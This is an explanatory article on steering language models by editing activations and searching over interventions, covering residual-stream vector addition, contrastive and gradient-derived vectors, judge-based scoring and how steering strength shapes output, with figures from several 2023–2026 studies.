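# Steering a language model toward chosen words and concepts with activation edits and Monte Carlo search

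## How a language model picks its next word, and where it can be pushed

Steering a language model means changing what it writes while it is writing, without retraining it. The aim may be narrow, such as getting one chosen word to appear, or broad, such as getting a story to turn to weddings. Some methods alter the numbers that the model computes on the way to its next word, while others alter only the choice among possible continuations. Both usually require a search, because nobody can tell just from inspecting a model which alteration will have the desired effect. The search needs a signal for when to stop. Signals that are easy to compute, such as how probable a certain word has become or how spread out the probabilities for the next word are, measure the desired behaviour only indirectly, so a search can reach its target value without producing that behaviour.

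### One token through a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a thousand-token essay takes a thousand runs.

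Most language models today are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. The model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Each layer then computes a new list for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of the word "plays", which the model has to connect with the word "Jordan" elsewhere in the sentence. The other part, a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms each token's activation by itself. Neither part overwrites the activation that came in. Both add their output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some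 rescaling, the layer equations that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out come to this, where h is the residual stream for a token:

h → h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h))

The residual stream at any layer equals the embedding plus everything that the layers up to that point have added. This view of transformers goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), who stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream does no processing of its own. It only carries the total from layer to layer. This is convenient for steering, because an experimenter can add another vector to the sum. A vector added after layer 15 joins the total in the same way as layer 15's output, and nothing in the architecture distinguishes the two.

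After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream h into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own direction u, a row of the unembedding matrix, and its logit is the dot product u · h, again leaving out a rescaling step. Since h is a sum, the logit is also a sum, with one contribution from each layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a single layer's contribution its direct logit attribution.

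### Softmax, sampling and output entropy

Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit z and dividing by the sum of these powers, p = e^z / Σ e^z. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and after the words "The cat slept on the" their logits are 4 for "mat", 3 for "sofa" and 2 for "roof". Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A program that samples from these probabilities will draw "roof" about one time in eleven, while one that always takes the top token will never produce it. Many programs also divide the logits by a temperature before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 shifts probability toward the top token.

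Output entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely tokens has 3 bits. The toy example has 1.20 bits. Claude Shannon introduced the measure in his 1948 *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, where he showed that entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, rises with any shift towards equal probabilities, and peaks at log n when all n outcomes are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the maximum is about 17 bits.

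The entropy of real text is usually far below that ceiling. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, reason through competition mathematics problems and computed the entropy at more than a million tokens. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. If those figures use the natural logarithm, as most machine-learning code does, 0.672 is 0.97 bits, so about one token in five was at least about as uncertain as a coin toss. The tokens with the highest entropy were often words such as "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could change direction. The nearly certain tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

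Text on ordinary web pages is less predictable. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has an output entropy above 5 bits in a non-negligible share of contexts from such pages, which means the next token is more uncertain than an even choice among 32 tokens. Entropy also depends on the amount of preceding text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that a peak near zero entropy emerges as the context grows longer. An entropy of half a bit is therefore unremarkable in the middle of a derivation but may be rather low at the start of a blog post.

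### Pushing at the output

The simplest push changes the logits just before the softmax. Adding a number b to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds relative to each other token by e^b. In the toy example, a push on "roof" has the following effect.

| Added to the logit of "roof" | p(mat) | p(sofa) | p(roof) | Output entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 bits |
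| 2 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 1.47 bits |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.40 bits |

As the push gets stronger, the entropy rises and then falls. A weak push evens out the probabilities by bringing "roof" close to "mat", and only a strong push concentrates most of the probability on one token. Entropy also doesn't depend on which token has which probability. If the push had mistakenly raised "sofa" to 0.94, with the other two at 0.05 and 0.02, the entropy would still be 0.40 bits.

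Changing the temperature is another way to steer the output, and its effect depends on which tokens it applies to. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored much better when they raised the temperature only at the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy than when they raised it only at the other 80%. Raising it at those other tokens could turn the output into nonsense.

Reweighting one token at a time takes no account of what comes after. Suppose the target is a sentence that contains "roof" and makes sense. A large bonus for "roof" after "She poured the milk into the" produces the word but makes the sentence nonsensical. Sequential Monte Carlo instead keeps several partial texts going at once and shifts weight towards those in which "roof" is about to fit. It therefore steers whole stretches of text, and it can drop texts that reach a dead end.

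### Pushing inside the model

The other place to push is the residual stream. The experimenter picks a direction v, known as a steering vector, and a multiplier α, the steering strength, and replaces h with h + αv while the model runs. (Activation addition is the usual name for this.)

Adding the vector after the last layer changes each token's logit by α times u · v, up to the rescaling, so the edit shifts many logits at once. If the vector is added earlier, this formula is not enough to predict the result, because every later layer takes the altered total as its input. Attention may draw on different tokens than before, and the MLPs, which are nonlinear, may amplify the change, cancel it or turn it into something else. The edit also affects later tokens directly, because attention at those tokens draws on the altered activations. A bonus on a logit affects later tokens only through the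 token that the program draws.

Editing activations in the middle layers can affect a topic or a tone across many different wordings, which no fixed list of bonuses for single tokens could do. However, the experimenter can't know in advance how the edit will change the next-token probabilities. Most researchers have accepted that trade-off. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) note that most studies intervene on the residual stream, while fewer work on attention or at the output end.

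### Target tokens and target concepts

How to check whether steering worked depends on its goal. If the goal is to make a single token likely, called the target token, one run of the model is enough to measure that token's probability after the prompt. Multiple-choice tests of steering can work this way, by comparing the logits of the answer options.

Many words fall outside this simple case because a model may split them into several tokens. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", where a high probability for "photo" could equally mean that the model is about to write "photograph". A program can still check for a longer string by searching the finished text, without any judgement, but getting a model to produce that string can be hard. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to steer three open models of 8 or 9 billion parameters into ending every reply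 with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!". Every method that edited the models' internals scored 0% on all three models, while putting the instruction in the prompt worked.

A target concept is a topic, style or behaviour that many different texts can express, so detecting it requires reading the text. Counting words is unreliable, because a paragraph about a bride and her vows may never contain "wedding", and a useless text that repeats "wedding" forty times would still pass. Researchers mostly use a second language model, called the judge, to read the text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instructs its judge to rate by meaning, since a text may express the concept without the exact words of its label. Judges usually rate quality as well, because a text can be on topic but still poor. *Steerable by Design* (2026) has its judge give 0, 1 or 2 points each for the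 concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. It then combines the instruction and fluency scores so that a zero on either makes the combined score zero.

Judges also make mistakes, and how many seems to depend on the question. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used a judge to sort outputs into normal, related to the concept, or corrupted. Its labels matched a human annotator's 94% of the time, though the sample had only about 25 texts in each of the first two classes. Rating on a scale is harder. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), judge and human raters gave the same score for instruction following in 817 of 1,188 cases, a kappa of 0.456, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge's score is a much closer measure of the intended behaviour than a token probability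 is, but it is still an indirect one.

### Why steering needs a search

Steering toward "roof" or toward weddings requires choosing a direction, a layer, a strength and the token positions at which to apply the push, and no formula gives the right combination. Deshpande and colleagues count 14 adjustable settings in a typical steering setup. They tested 136 configurations as sources of training data for safety classifiers, and only 41 did better than prompting the model for the same kind of text. Theory narrows the choices somewhat. Barez and colleagues describe a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final one, averaged over many prompts. Because the estimate covers small changes and an average prompt, a strong push on a particular prompt still needs a test. Testing is easy, since it only involves applying the edit, running the model and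 looking at the output. Some recent methods steer at all layers at once, which removes the choice of layer but not the other choices.

Each combination to be tried is a candidate intervention. The directions can come from comparing activations on contrasting texts, from random draws, or from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction in the set is called a feature. Many features respond to something a person can name, which makes them ready-made directions to try for steering.

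Monte Carlo methods use random draws to estimate a quantity that is too laborious to calculate or to search a space that is too large to go through in order. To estimate how often a steered model writes about weddings, one can sample 100 texts and count the ones about weddings. If there are 30, the estimate is 30% with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many texts. To search for a good intervention, one can draw candidates at random, score each and keep the best.

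Scoring candidates takes far more computation when the target is a concept than when it is a token. Four directions, 32 layers and ten strengths make 1,280 candidates. For a target token and a single prompt, scoring them all takes 1,280 runs of the model. For a target concept, generating 100 texts of 256 tokens per candidate (the sample that Deshpande and colleagues used for each configuration) takes nearly 33 million steps of the generation loop, and the judge then has to score 128,000 texts.

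## Finding a direction and adding it to the activations

Adding a steering vector to the residual stream, so that h becomes h' = h + αv, takes a line or two of code. It is harder to find a v that makes the desired word or topic more likely while changing little else. Researchers usually subtract one prompt's activations from another's, average these differences over many prompt pairs, or use gradient descent to find a vector that makes a given output probable.

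### Subtracting one prompt from another

Activation addition needs very little data, as Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. To steer GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, toward weddings, they ran it once on the word "weddings" and once on a blank prompt, then subtracted the second run's activations at one layer from the first's. They added the difference to the activations of the prompt they wanted the model to continue, starting at its first token. If the two contrasting prompts are several tokens long, the subtraction gives one vector per token, and the shorter prompt is padded with spaces to match the longer one.

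They tried the wedding vector at every layer with the opening "I went up to my friend and said". At the best layer, the sixth of 48, more than 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, which was all the test checked for, against about 2% without steering. Steering had less effect on other topics. It raised the relevance of the text, as judged by GPT-3.5, by 5 to 20% on most of them, but not on "art".

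A further test used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Adding the wedding vector lowered perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and left it almost unchanged on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence lowered it nearly as much on the wedding sentences but raised it by 13% on the others. The vector was therefore more selective than the one-word prompt, though a better prompt might have been as selective.

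The choice of prompt to subtract matters a great deal. With "Love" minus "Hate", GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love, but with "Love" minus a blank prompt, it continued with insults. This is possibly because love and hate both involve strong feeling toward a person, which subtracting "Hate" removes and subtracting a blank prompt does not. Turner and colleagues found their pairs by trial and error.

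They also tested whether activation addition does no more than add an extra word to the prompt. Adding the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20 hardly changed the text, while adding the difference between their layer-20 activations made it clearly angrier. Most of the vector's useful content must therefore come from the processing in the first 20 layers.

### Averaging over many pairs

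A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. One question, for example, asks the model whether it consents to a change in the way it talks, with yes as answer A and no as answer B. If a⁺ is the activation at the letter for the wanted behaviour and a⁻ the activation at the other letter, the steering vector is

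v = (1/N) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

The sum runs over all N pairs. At inference, the vector goes onto every token after the user's prompt.

Averaging keeps any difference that all the pairs share, so if A were always the wanted answer, v would largely be a vector for the letter A. Panickssery and colleagues therefore plotted the activations to see whether they also separated by behaviour. This separation appeared from about a third of the way through the layers.

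Adding the vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, raised the average probability of the answer that accepts such changes from 0.57 to 0.83 over 50 new questions. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. Six of the seven behaviours tested rose when their vectors were added. The exception was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which fell from 0.63 to 0.60. In free text from the smaller 7B model, rated by GPT-4 out of 10, sycophancy did rise, from 0.58 to 1.26, but refusal stayed at 4.62. The difference in model size may explain some of this mismatch, but it is still a reason to be wary of using answer letters to predict free text.

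### How the edit reaches the target's logit

Neither of these methods uses the model's output to construct v. The later layers determine whether adding v makes a particular token more likely, and a first-order approximation can estimate this effect when the added vector is small.

The target token's logit is z = u · h_L, where u is its row of the unembedding matrix and h_L is the residual stream after the last layer (leaving out the rescaling step, as before). Each layer k after the edit takes in h_k and adds an output F_k(h_k):

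h_{k+1} = h_k + F_k(h_k)

A small change δ in the input of this layer changes what comes out by about (I + F'_k)δ, where I is the identity matrix and F'_k is the matrix of the layer's derivatives. The edit at layer ℓ starts as δ = αv. Multiplying by the matrix of each later layer in turn gives a change of about αJv in h_L, with

J = (I + F'_{L−1}) … (I + F'_ℓ)

This product is known as the Jacobian. The change in the target's logit is then

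Δz ≈ α u · (Jv) = α (Jᵀu) · v

*CoRect* (2026) derives the same formula and adds that the effects of edits at several layers sum. The vector Jᵀu is the target token's output direction carried back to layer ℓ. For a given length, a vector pointing along Jᵀu raises the logit fastest.

Multiplying out J gives I plus many terms that involve the later layers. The I term contributes αu · v, the effect v would have if it didn't change the later layers' outputs. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) makes the same split without approximation by writing the final residual stream as h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is everything the later layers add. The αv term always reaches the end of the stream, but R(α) may reinforce or counteract it.

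The formula becomes unreliable for large shifts. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) analyzes a single MLP, where the approximation relies on a curved function's slope at the current activation, so the error grows with the square of the shift. Suppose the formula predicts a logit increase of 1 at α = 1 and is off by 0.1. At α = 10 it predicts an increase of 10, but the error has grown a hundredfold to about 10.

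J also differs from prompt to prompt. *First-Order Steering* (2026) computes steering vectors from a related set of derivatives. It fits one set of vectors to many activation samples, so they are right on average but may be wrong for a particular prompt.

Softmax then determines how much a higher logit raises the token's probability. If a token has a probability of 1% and an edit raises its logit by 5 without changing the others, its odds are multiplied by e⁵, or about 148. They go from 1:99 to about 148:99, which is a probability of 60%. The same edit would raise a token that starts at 0.01% to only 1.5%.

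However, an edit to the residual stream rarely leaves the other logits unchanged. The table shows what happens if a rival token starts at 50% and the vector also raises its logit.

| Change in logits | Target | Rival | All other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 50% | 49% |
| Target +5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Target +5, rival +3 | 12% | 84% | 4% |

In the last row, the target's logit has risen by the planned 5, but the model will still usually write the rival. For small edits, the change in the target's log probability is about the change in its logit, Δz, minus the average logit change over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A search that scores vectors by the target's logit alone would ignore that average.

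### Letting gradient descent choose the vector

Gradient descent works backwards from the wanted output. For a prompt x and a wanted output y, the loss is

L(v) = −log p(y | x, with v added)

The optimiser starts from a small random v, computes how the loss changes with each entry of v, moves v slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The model's weights stay fixed. For a single target token, each step follows αJᵀ(u − Σ p_i u_i), where u_i and p_i are the output direction and current probability of token i. This pushes the target's logit up relative to the weighted average of all the logits, which solves the problem with the rival token. The optimiser recomputes J at every step, so it isn't limited to small pushes. For a longer output, the loss is the sum of its tokens' losses.

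The loss covers only the output the experimenter specified. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) uses one target token for each behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment and "I" for refusal, as in "I can't help with that". But "I" can also begin a compliant reply, such as "I'd be happy to help". Using a whole sentence as the target avoids this ambiguity, though the vector may then encode only that sentence and nothing more general. Turner and colleagues describe work from 2022 in which vectors optimised for individual sentences made a model reproduce those sentences almost exactly.

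Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, set stricter conditions for edits. They gave small models prompts with two competing answers. For example, one prompt falsely stated that Paris is the capital of Germany, then asked what Germany's capital is. The edit had to make the model favour "Berlin", and the same edit with its sign reversed had to make it favour "Paris". They scored edits on three criteria.

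Effectiveness measures whether both flips succeed. With c for the correct token, w for the wrong one, z⁺ for logits under the edit and z⁻ for logits under the reversed edit, it is

E = −average of [max(0, z⁺_w − z⁺_c) + max(0, z⁻_c − z⁻_w)]

A score of 0 means every flip worked, and a negative score gives the average shortfall in logits. Faithfulness measures how little the edit disturbs other tokens. Stoehr and colleagues compute it as the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the steered next-token probabilities are from the original ones. This divergence includes the two answer tokens, so a flip lowers the score even if nothing else changes. For example, swapping probabilities of 90% and 10% gives a divergence of 2.5 bits. The last criterion, minimality, favours edits with few numbers that differ noticeably from zero.

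They compared additive vectors with activation scaling, which multiplies an existing activation by a number and so can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model has already computed there. With one edit per token and layer, a 19-token prompt in GPT-2-XL requires 1,459,200 adjustable numbers for additive vectors and 912 for scaling. The two methods balanced effectiveness and faithfulness about equally well, but scaling was far better on minimality.

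Its disadvantage appeared on new prompts. The table shows effectiveness on the capital-city task with GPT2-Small, including a variant that computes each scaling factor from the activation.

| Edit | Training prompts | New prompts, same template | Different template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Fixed scaling | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Scaling computed from the activation | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

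The additive vectors worked almost perfectly on new prompts with the same template, but all three edits did much worse when the wording changed. Stoehr and colleagues fitted the additive vectors five times on the same prompt and got a different direction each time. The first-order formula suggests why. An activation in GPT-2-XL has 1,600 entries, but for small edits, a flip between two tokens depends only on the component of v along a single direction. The loss hardly constrains the rest of v, which may have unintended effects on other prompts.

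### Steering toward single words

Pairs of opposite answers suit behaviours such as refusal, but a word such as "bank" has no natural opposite. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs of prompts that each have the model guess a word from a list of clues. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", the positive prompt gives the clues money, finance, teller and account, and the negative prompt replaces the last two with bonds and reserve. The shared clues keep the two prompts close in meaning, and neither prompt contains the answer. The steering vector is again the average difference in activations, taken at the last token.

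The whole procedure is automatic. It looks up related words in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and has GPT-4o pick the suitable ones. GPT-4o then writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words, and four filters cut these to about 130:

- A rule-based filter removes lists that contain the answer, a near-synonym or a vague clue such as "thing", and pairs whose lists differ too much in length.
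- GPT-4o checks each remaining pair for leaks and for clues that don't fit.
- A simple classifier tries to tell the positive lists from the negative ones by the model's final-layer activations, and pairs that it can't separate well enough drop out.
- The last filter merges near-duplicates.

The 15 target words were belief, ambiguity, moral, guilt, luck, bank, teacher, airport, clinic, machine, responsibility, betrayal, blame, negligence and fault. For each of them, the test used 50 sentence openings that lead to the target word anyway, 50 that lead to the related source word and 50 that lead to something unrelated. GPT-4o rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how clearly they had shifted to the target. As a baseline, Wang, Cowley and colleagues took the difference between the two words' input embeddings, scaled it to the same length and added it at the same layer. These are the averages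 for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Opening leads to | Clue lists: score | Clue lists: rise in perplexity | Embeddings: score | Embeddings: rise in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target word | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 2.17 |
| Source word | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.71 |
| Unrelated word | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

The middle row is the most important test because the vector has to replace one word with another. A score of 0.66 is less than a partial shift on the judge's scale, so steering toward single words works only some of the time. Individual scores in that row range from 0.44 for "ambiguity" to 0.94 for "negligence". The low scores for unrelated openings are encouraging because they mean the vector seldom inserts its word where it doesn't belong.

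The embedding baseline did poorly, as Turner and colleagues' experiment with "Anger" and "Calm" would suggest. One of its failures shows why a target token is a poor substitute for a target concept. After "The government moved public reserves to the", the unsteered model wrote "treasury", and the clue-list vector produced "bank for safekeeping". The embedding vector produced "bank of the river", which uses the wrong sense of "bank" but would still pass a check for the token.

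A vector built from "treasury" alone didn't reliably turn "lender" into "bank". Averaging the vectors for five source words raised the median score to 0.79, and the averaged vector scored 0.59 on related words not used to build it.

Clue lists also steered behaviour better than answer letters did. When steering toward honesty and away from sycophancy, a clue-list vector scored 1.54 on prompts that invited flattery, against 1.24 for contrastive activation addition. On prompts where agreeing was the right response, the clue-list vector caused less needless disagreement, scoring 0.30 against 0.62. Both methods average differences in activations, so the choice of contrast probably explains much of the gap.

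### Unwanted content in the contrast

A contrast is impure when the positive and negative examples differ in something other than the target concept. Suppose 90% of the positive examples and 10% of the negative ones are about cooking. If the concept adds a vector c to the activations and cooking adds a vector k, the average difference is c + 0.8k. Collecting more examples with the same imbalance only makes the estimate of c + 0.8k more precise. Adding this vector pushes every steered token toward both the concept and cooking, and a larger α strengthens both effects.

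Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from skewed training topics in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They used ten concepts from AxBench and drew about 90% of the training examples from one cluster of topics. AxBench gives text a combined score from 0 to 2 for concept expression, instruction following and fluency. The score of an ordinary mean-based steering vector fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector's cosine similarity with the planted topic direction was 0.849 (1 means identical directions, 0 means unrelated), so it mostly represented the topic.

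Their remedy, contrastive covariance steering, uses examples of other concepts to find out which directions are not specific to the target. It first computes the mean activation for each concept and the average of these means, m. The uncorrected steering vector d runs from m to the target concept's mean. For each concept, the method also computes a scatter matrix S, the average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ over its examples, which records how far the activations lie from m in each direction. It then forms

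A = S_target − r × (average S of the other concepts)

where r sets the penalty on variation that the other concepts share. The eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the target's activations stand out most from the others. The method keeps the part of d that lies along them and discards the rest.

On the skewed data, the corrected vector scored 0.543 and had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the planted topic. Removing the topic direction by hand, which requires knowing it, gave 0.583. But the correction depends on the other concepts' examples, so if a certain style varies only in the target's examples, the method cannot distinguish that style from the concept.

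In the main comparison, the method beat six other steering methods on all four benchmarks and all three models. On AxBench with Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, it scored 0.84, against 0.48 for contrastive activation addition. Ratings of 296 texts by 23 people ranked the methods in the same order as the automatic judge did. Asking for the concept in the prompt did better on AxBench, scoring 1.03, but the corrected vectors beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion.

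### Replacing the vector with a learned map

Even a clean vector gives every token the same push. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) replace it with a small network that looks at the current activations and a written description of the concept, and computes a separate push for each token. Their method, flow-based steering, applies the push in N small steps:

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · f(h_k, t_k, concept)

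Here f is the network's output, t_k is the progress so far and T takes the place of the steering strength. If f always returned the same vector v, the steps would add up to Tv, which is ordinary activation addition with α = T. Because f depends on the activation, the direction can change from step to step.

The network learns from about 16,000 concepts by raising the probability of texts that express them. Its loss is the same kind used for a gradient-optimised vector. It needs no negative examples, which removes one source of mismatch, but the positive examples can still carry an unwanted topic or style. A penalty during training discourages the network from using similar directions for different concepts. Without this penalty, the AxBench score on new concepts fell from 1.015 to 0.932.

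With three steps and the same value of T for all concepts, the method scored 1.015 on unseen concepts with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting. With Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 1.113 and 1.091. The 9B difference could be noise, since the 95% interval for the method's 2B score is 0.968 to 1.060. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Xenos and colleagues, who used a different judge and different concepts.

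Much of the gain seems to come from adapting the push to the activation and the concept. When Jin and colleagues allowed only one step, the 2B model scored 0.837, still above prompting. With more steps, the paths curved. The early steps pointed in a direction common to many concepts, and the later ones turned toward the target concept. The pushes on different tokens of the same text had an average cosine similarity of only 0.294, whereas a fixed vector would give 1.

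The network that provides this flexibility has 97.6 million trainable parameters for Gemma-2-2B, slows down generation, and works only with the model whose activations it learned to steer. It also needs thousands of training concepts to outperform prompting, scoring below it with 1,900 concepts and above it with 5,500.

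## How strong the push should be

As the steering strength α rises from zero, the output usually goes through the same three stages. At first it doesn't visibly change, then the concept appears in fluent text, and finally the model starts to repeat itself or write nonsense, and the concept often disappears as well.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, mapped these stages with 1.4 million steered answers. They steered three open models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters toward 150 concepts, from emojis to a lawyer persona, on the same 50 instructions. They tried 45 strengths for vectors built from average differences and 18 for vectors taken from a linear classifier. A judge model sorted the answers into under-steered (coherent but without the concept), successful, and over-steered (incoherent). Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of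 600 answers (kappa 0.83).

As α rose, fewer answers were under-steered and more were over-steered, so the success rate climbed and then fell. Only 11 to 23% of answers were successes, depending on the model and the type of vector. These figures include strengths that were far too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen α would succeed more often. They exclude cases where the unsteered model already expressed the concept. Surface features such as emojis and upper case had the lowest success rates, at 7 to 15%.

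The useful range of α also varied so much that a value that works in one setup may not work in another. For some concepts, a small increase in α took the text from not showing the concept to being incoherent, while others had a wide range of workable strengths. The range varied less between prompts than between concepts. On two of the models, vectors from a classifier needed an α about 20 times as large as vectors from average differences. On the third model, the classifier vectors needed less than a twentieth of the α they needed on the other two.

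### Log-odds and the S-shaped response

The sudden appearance of a concept is what one would expect if steering adds to its log-odds. The odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, start from the assumption that a concept has its own direction d in activation space. They also assume that the activation h determines the concept's log-odds in a linear way:

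log-odds = d · h + b

Replacing h with h + αd adds α‖d‖² to the log-odds, where ‖d‖ is the length of d. Each unit of α therefore adds the same amount, a = ‖d‖², for every prompt. If c is the log-odds without steering, the probability of the concept becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(aα + c))

This is an S-shaped curve. Suppose a concept starts at 2% and each unit of α adds 2 to its log-odds.

| α | Log-odds | Probability |
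| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3.9 | 2% |
| 1 | −1.9 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 53% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 89% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 98% |

The second unit of α raises the probability by 40 percentage points, and the fourth by only 9.

Bigelow and colleagues describe this as changing the model's prior belief in the concept, meaning its belief before any evidence from the prompt. To test this, they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward five personas, including a narcissist and a moral nihilist. Each persona came with 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a certain statement, and they measured the probability of the answer that fitted the persona. The response was roughly linear for strengths between −1 and 1 and levelled off outside that range. When they fitted the curve with some strengths left out, its predictions for those strengths had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.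 They fitted the curve to averages over many questions, so the model may respond quite differently on a single question.

Examples in the prompt also shift the log-odds. With N example answers in the style of the persona, the formula becomes

log-odds = aα + c + γN^s

where γ and s are fitted numbers, and s is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before. Steering and examples can therefore replace each other. If γ were 1 and s were 0.5 in the example above, the unsteered model would need about 15 examples to reach even odds, and a push of α = 1 would reduce that to about 4. The predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. Near the crossover, a small change in α can flip the model's behaviour, while far below it the same change does almost nothing.

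The log-odds formula explains the rise but not the collapse at high strengths, since it predicts that p approaches 1 and stays there. A test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" also can't show whether the model would still write sensible text. Even on this test, the S-curve held only for strengths between −3 and 3 for three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that larger pushes take activations outside the region where the linear assumption holds. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

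*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* studies individual tokens instead of a single yes-or-no belief. In its theoretical model, tokens unrelated to the concept start to lose probability while the concept's tokens are still gaining it, which helps keep the output on topic. Next-token probabilities alone can't show how long a whole text stays coherent.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

In May 2024, the AI company Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a model steered to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge constantly. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, attempted the same with the Eiffel Tower and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The steering vector was a sparse autoencoder feature at layer 15 that responds to mentions of the tower. Even with a single vector and a single model, the right strength depended on the prompt:

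| Prompt | α = 8 | α = 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Who are you?" | The model claims to be a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
| "Give me some ideas for starting a business" | No obvious effect | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

Louapre then tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts. Weak pushes left the answers unchanged. At a certain threshold, mentions of the tower became more common, while fluency and instruction following dropped rather abruptly. Even stronger pushes produced strings such as "E E E E E", and the tower disappeared from the answers.

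The threshold was roughly half the length of a typical activation. Activations at layer 15 of this model have a length of about 15, and the steering vector has a length of 1, so α has to be around 7 or 8 before steering has much effect. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. A push of half the activation's length therefore turns the activation by about 27 degrees, and a push of its full length turns it by 45 degrees.

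The best strength (α) was about twice the feature's highest value on its training data, 4.77. Anthropic had reported using 5 to 10 times the maximum, which here would be an α of about 24 to 48. When α was above 20, Llama almost always produced gibberish. Louapre could not explain the difference, though Anthropic's model was much larger.

Even at the best strength, the results were poor. Over 400 new prompts, a judge gave average scores of 1.03 out of 2 for including the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The combined score, a harmonic mean that is zero if any of the three is zero, averaged 0.44. A plain instruction to mention the tower scored 1.67. Since the lowest combined score above zero is 1, at least 56% of the steered answers must have scored zero on at least one criterion. The separate averages don't show this because different answers failed on different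 criteria.

Louapre improved the results in two ways. Clamping the feature, which means setting it to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed amount to its current value, produced more mentions of the tower without harming fluency. The AxBench tests had found clamping less effective than adding on Gemma models, so the benefit may depend on the model or the concept. Lowering the temperature and penalising tokens the model had already written reduced repetition. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once was only marginally better than steering one.

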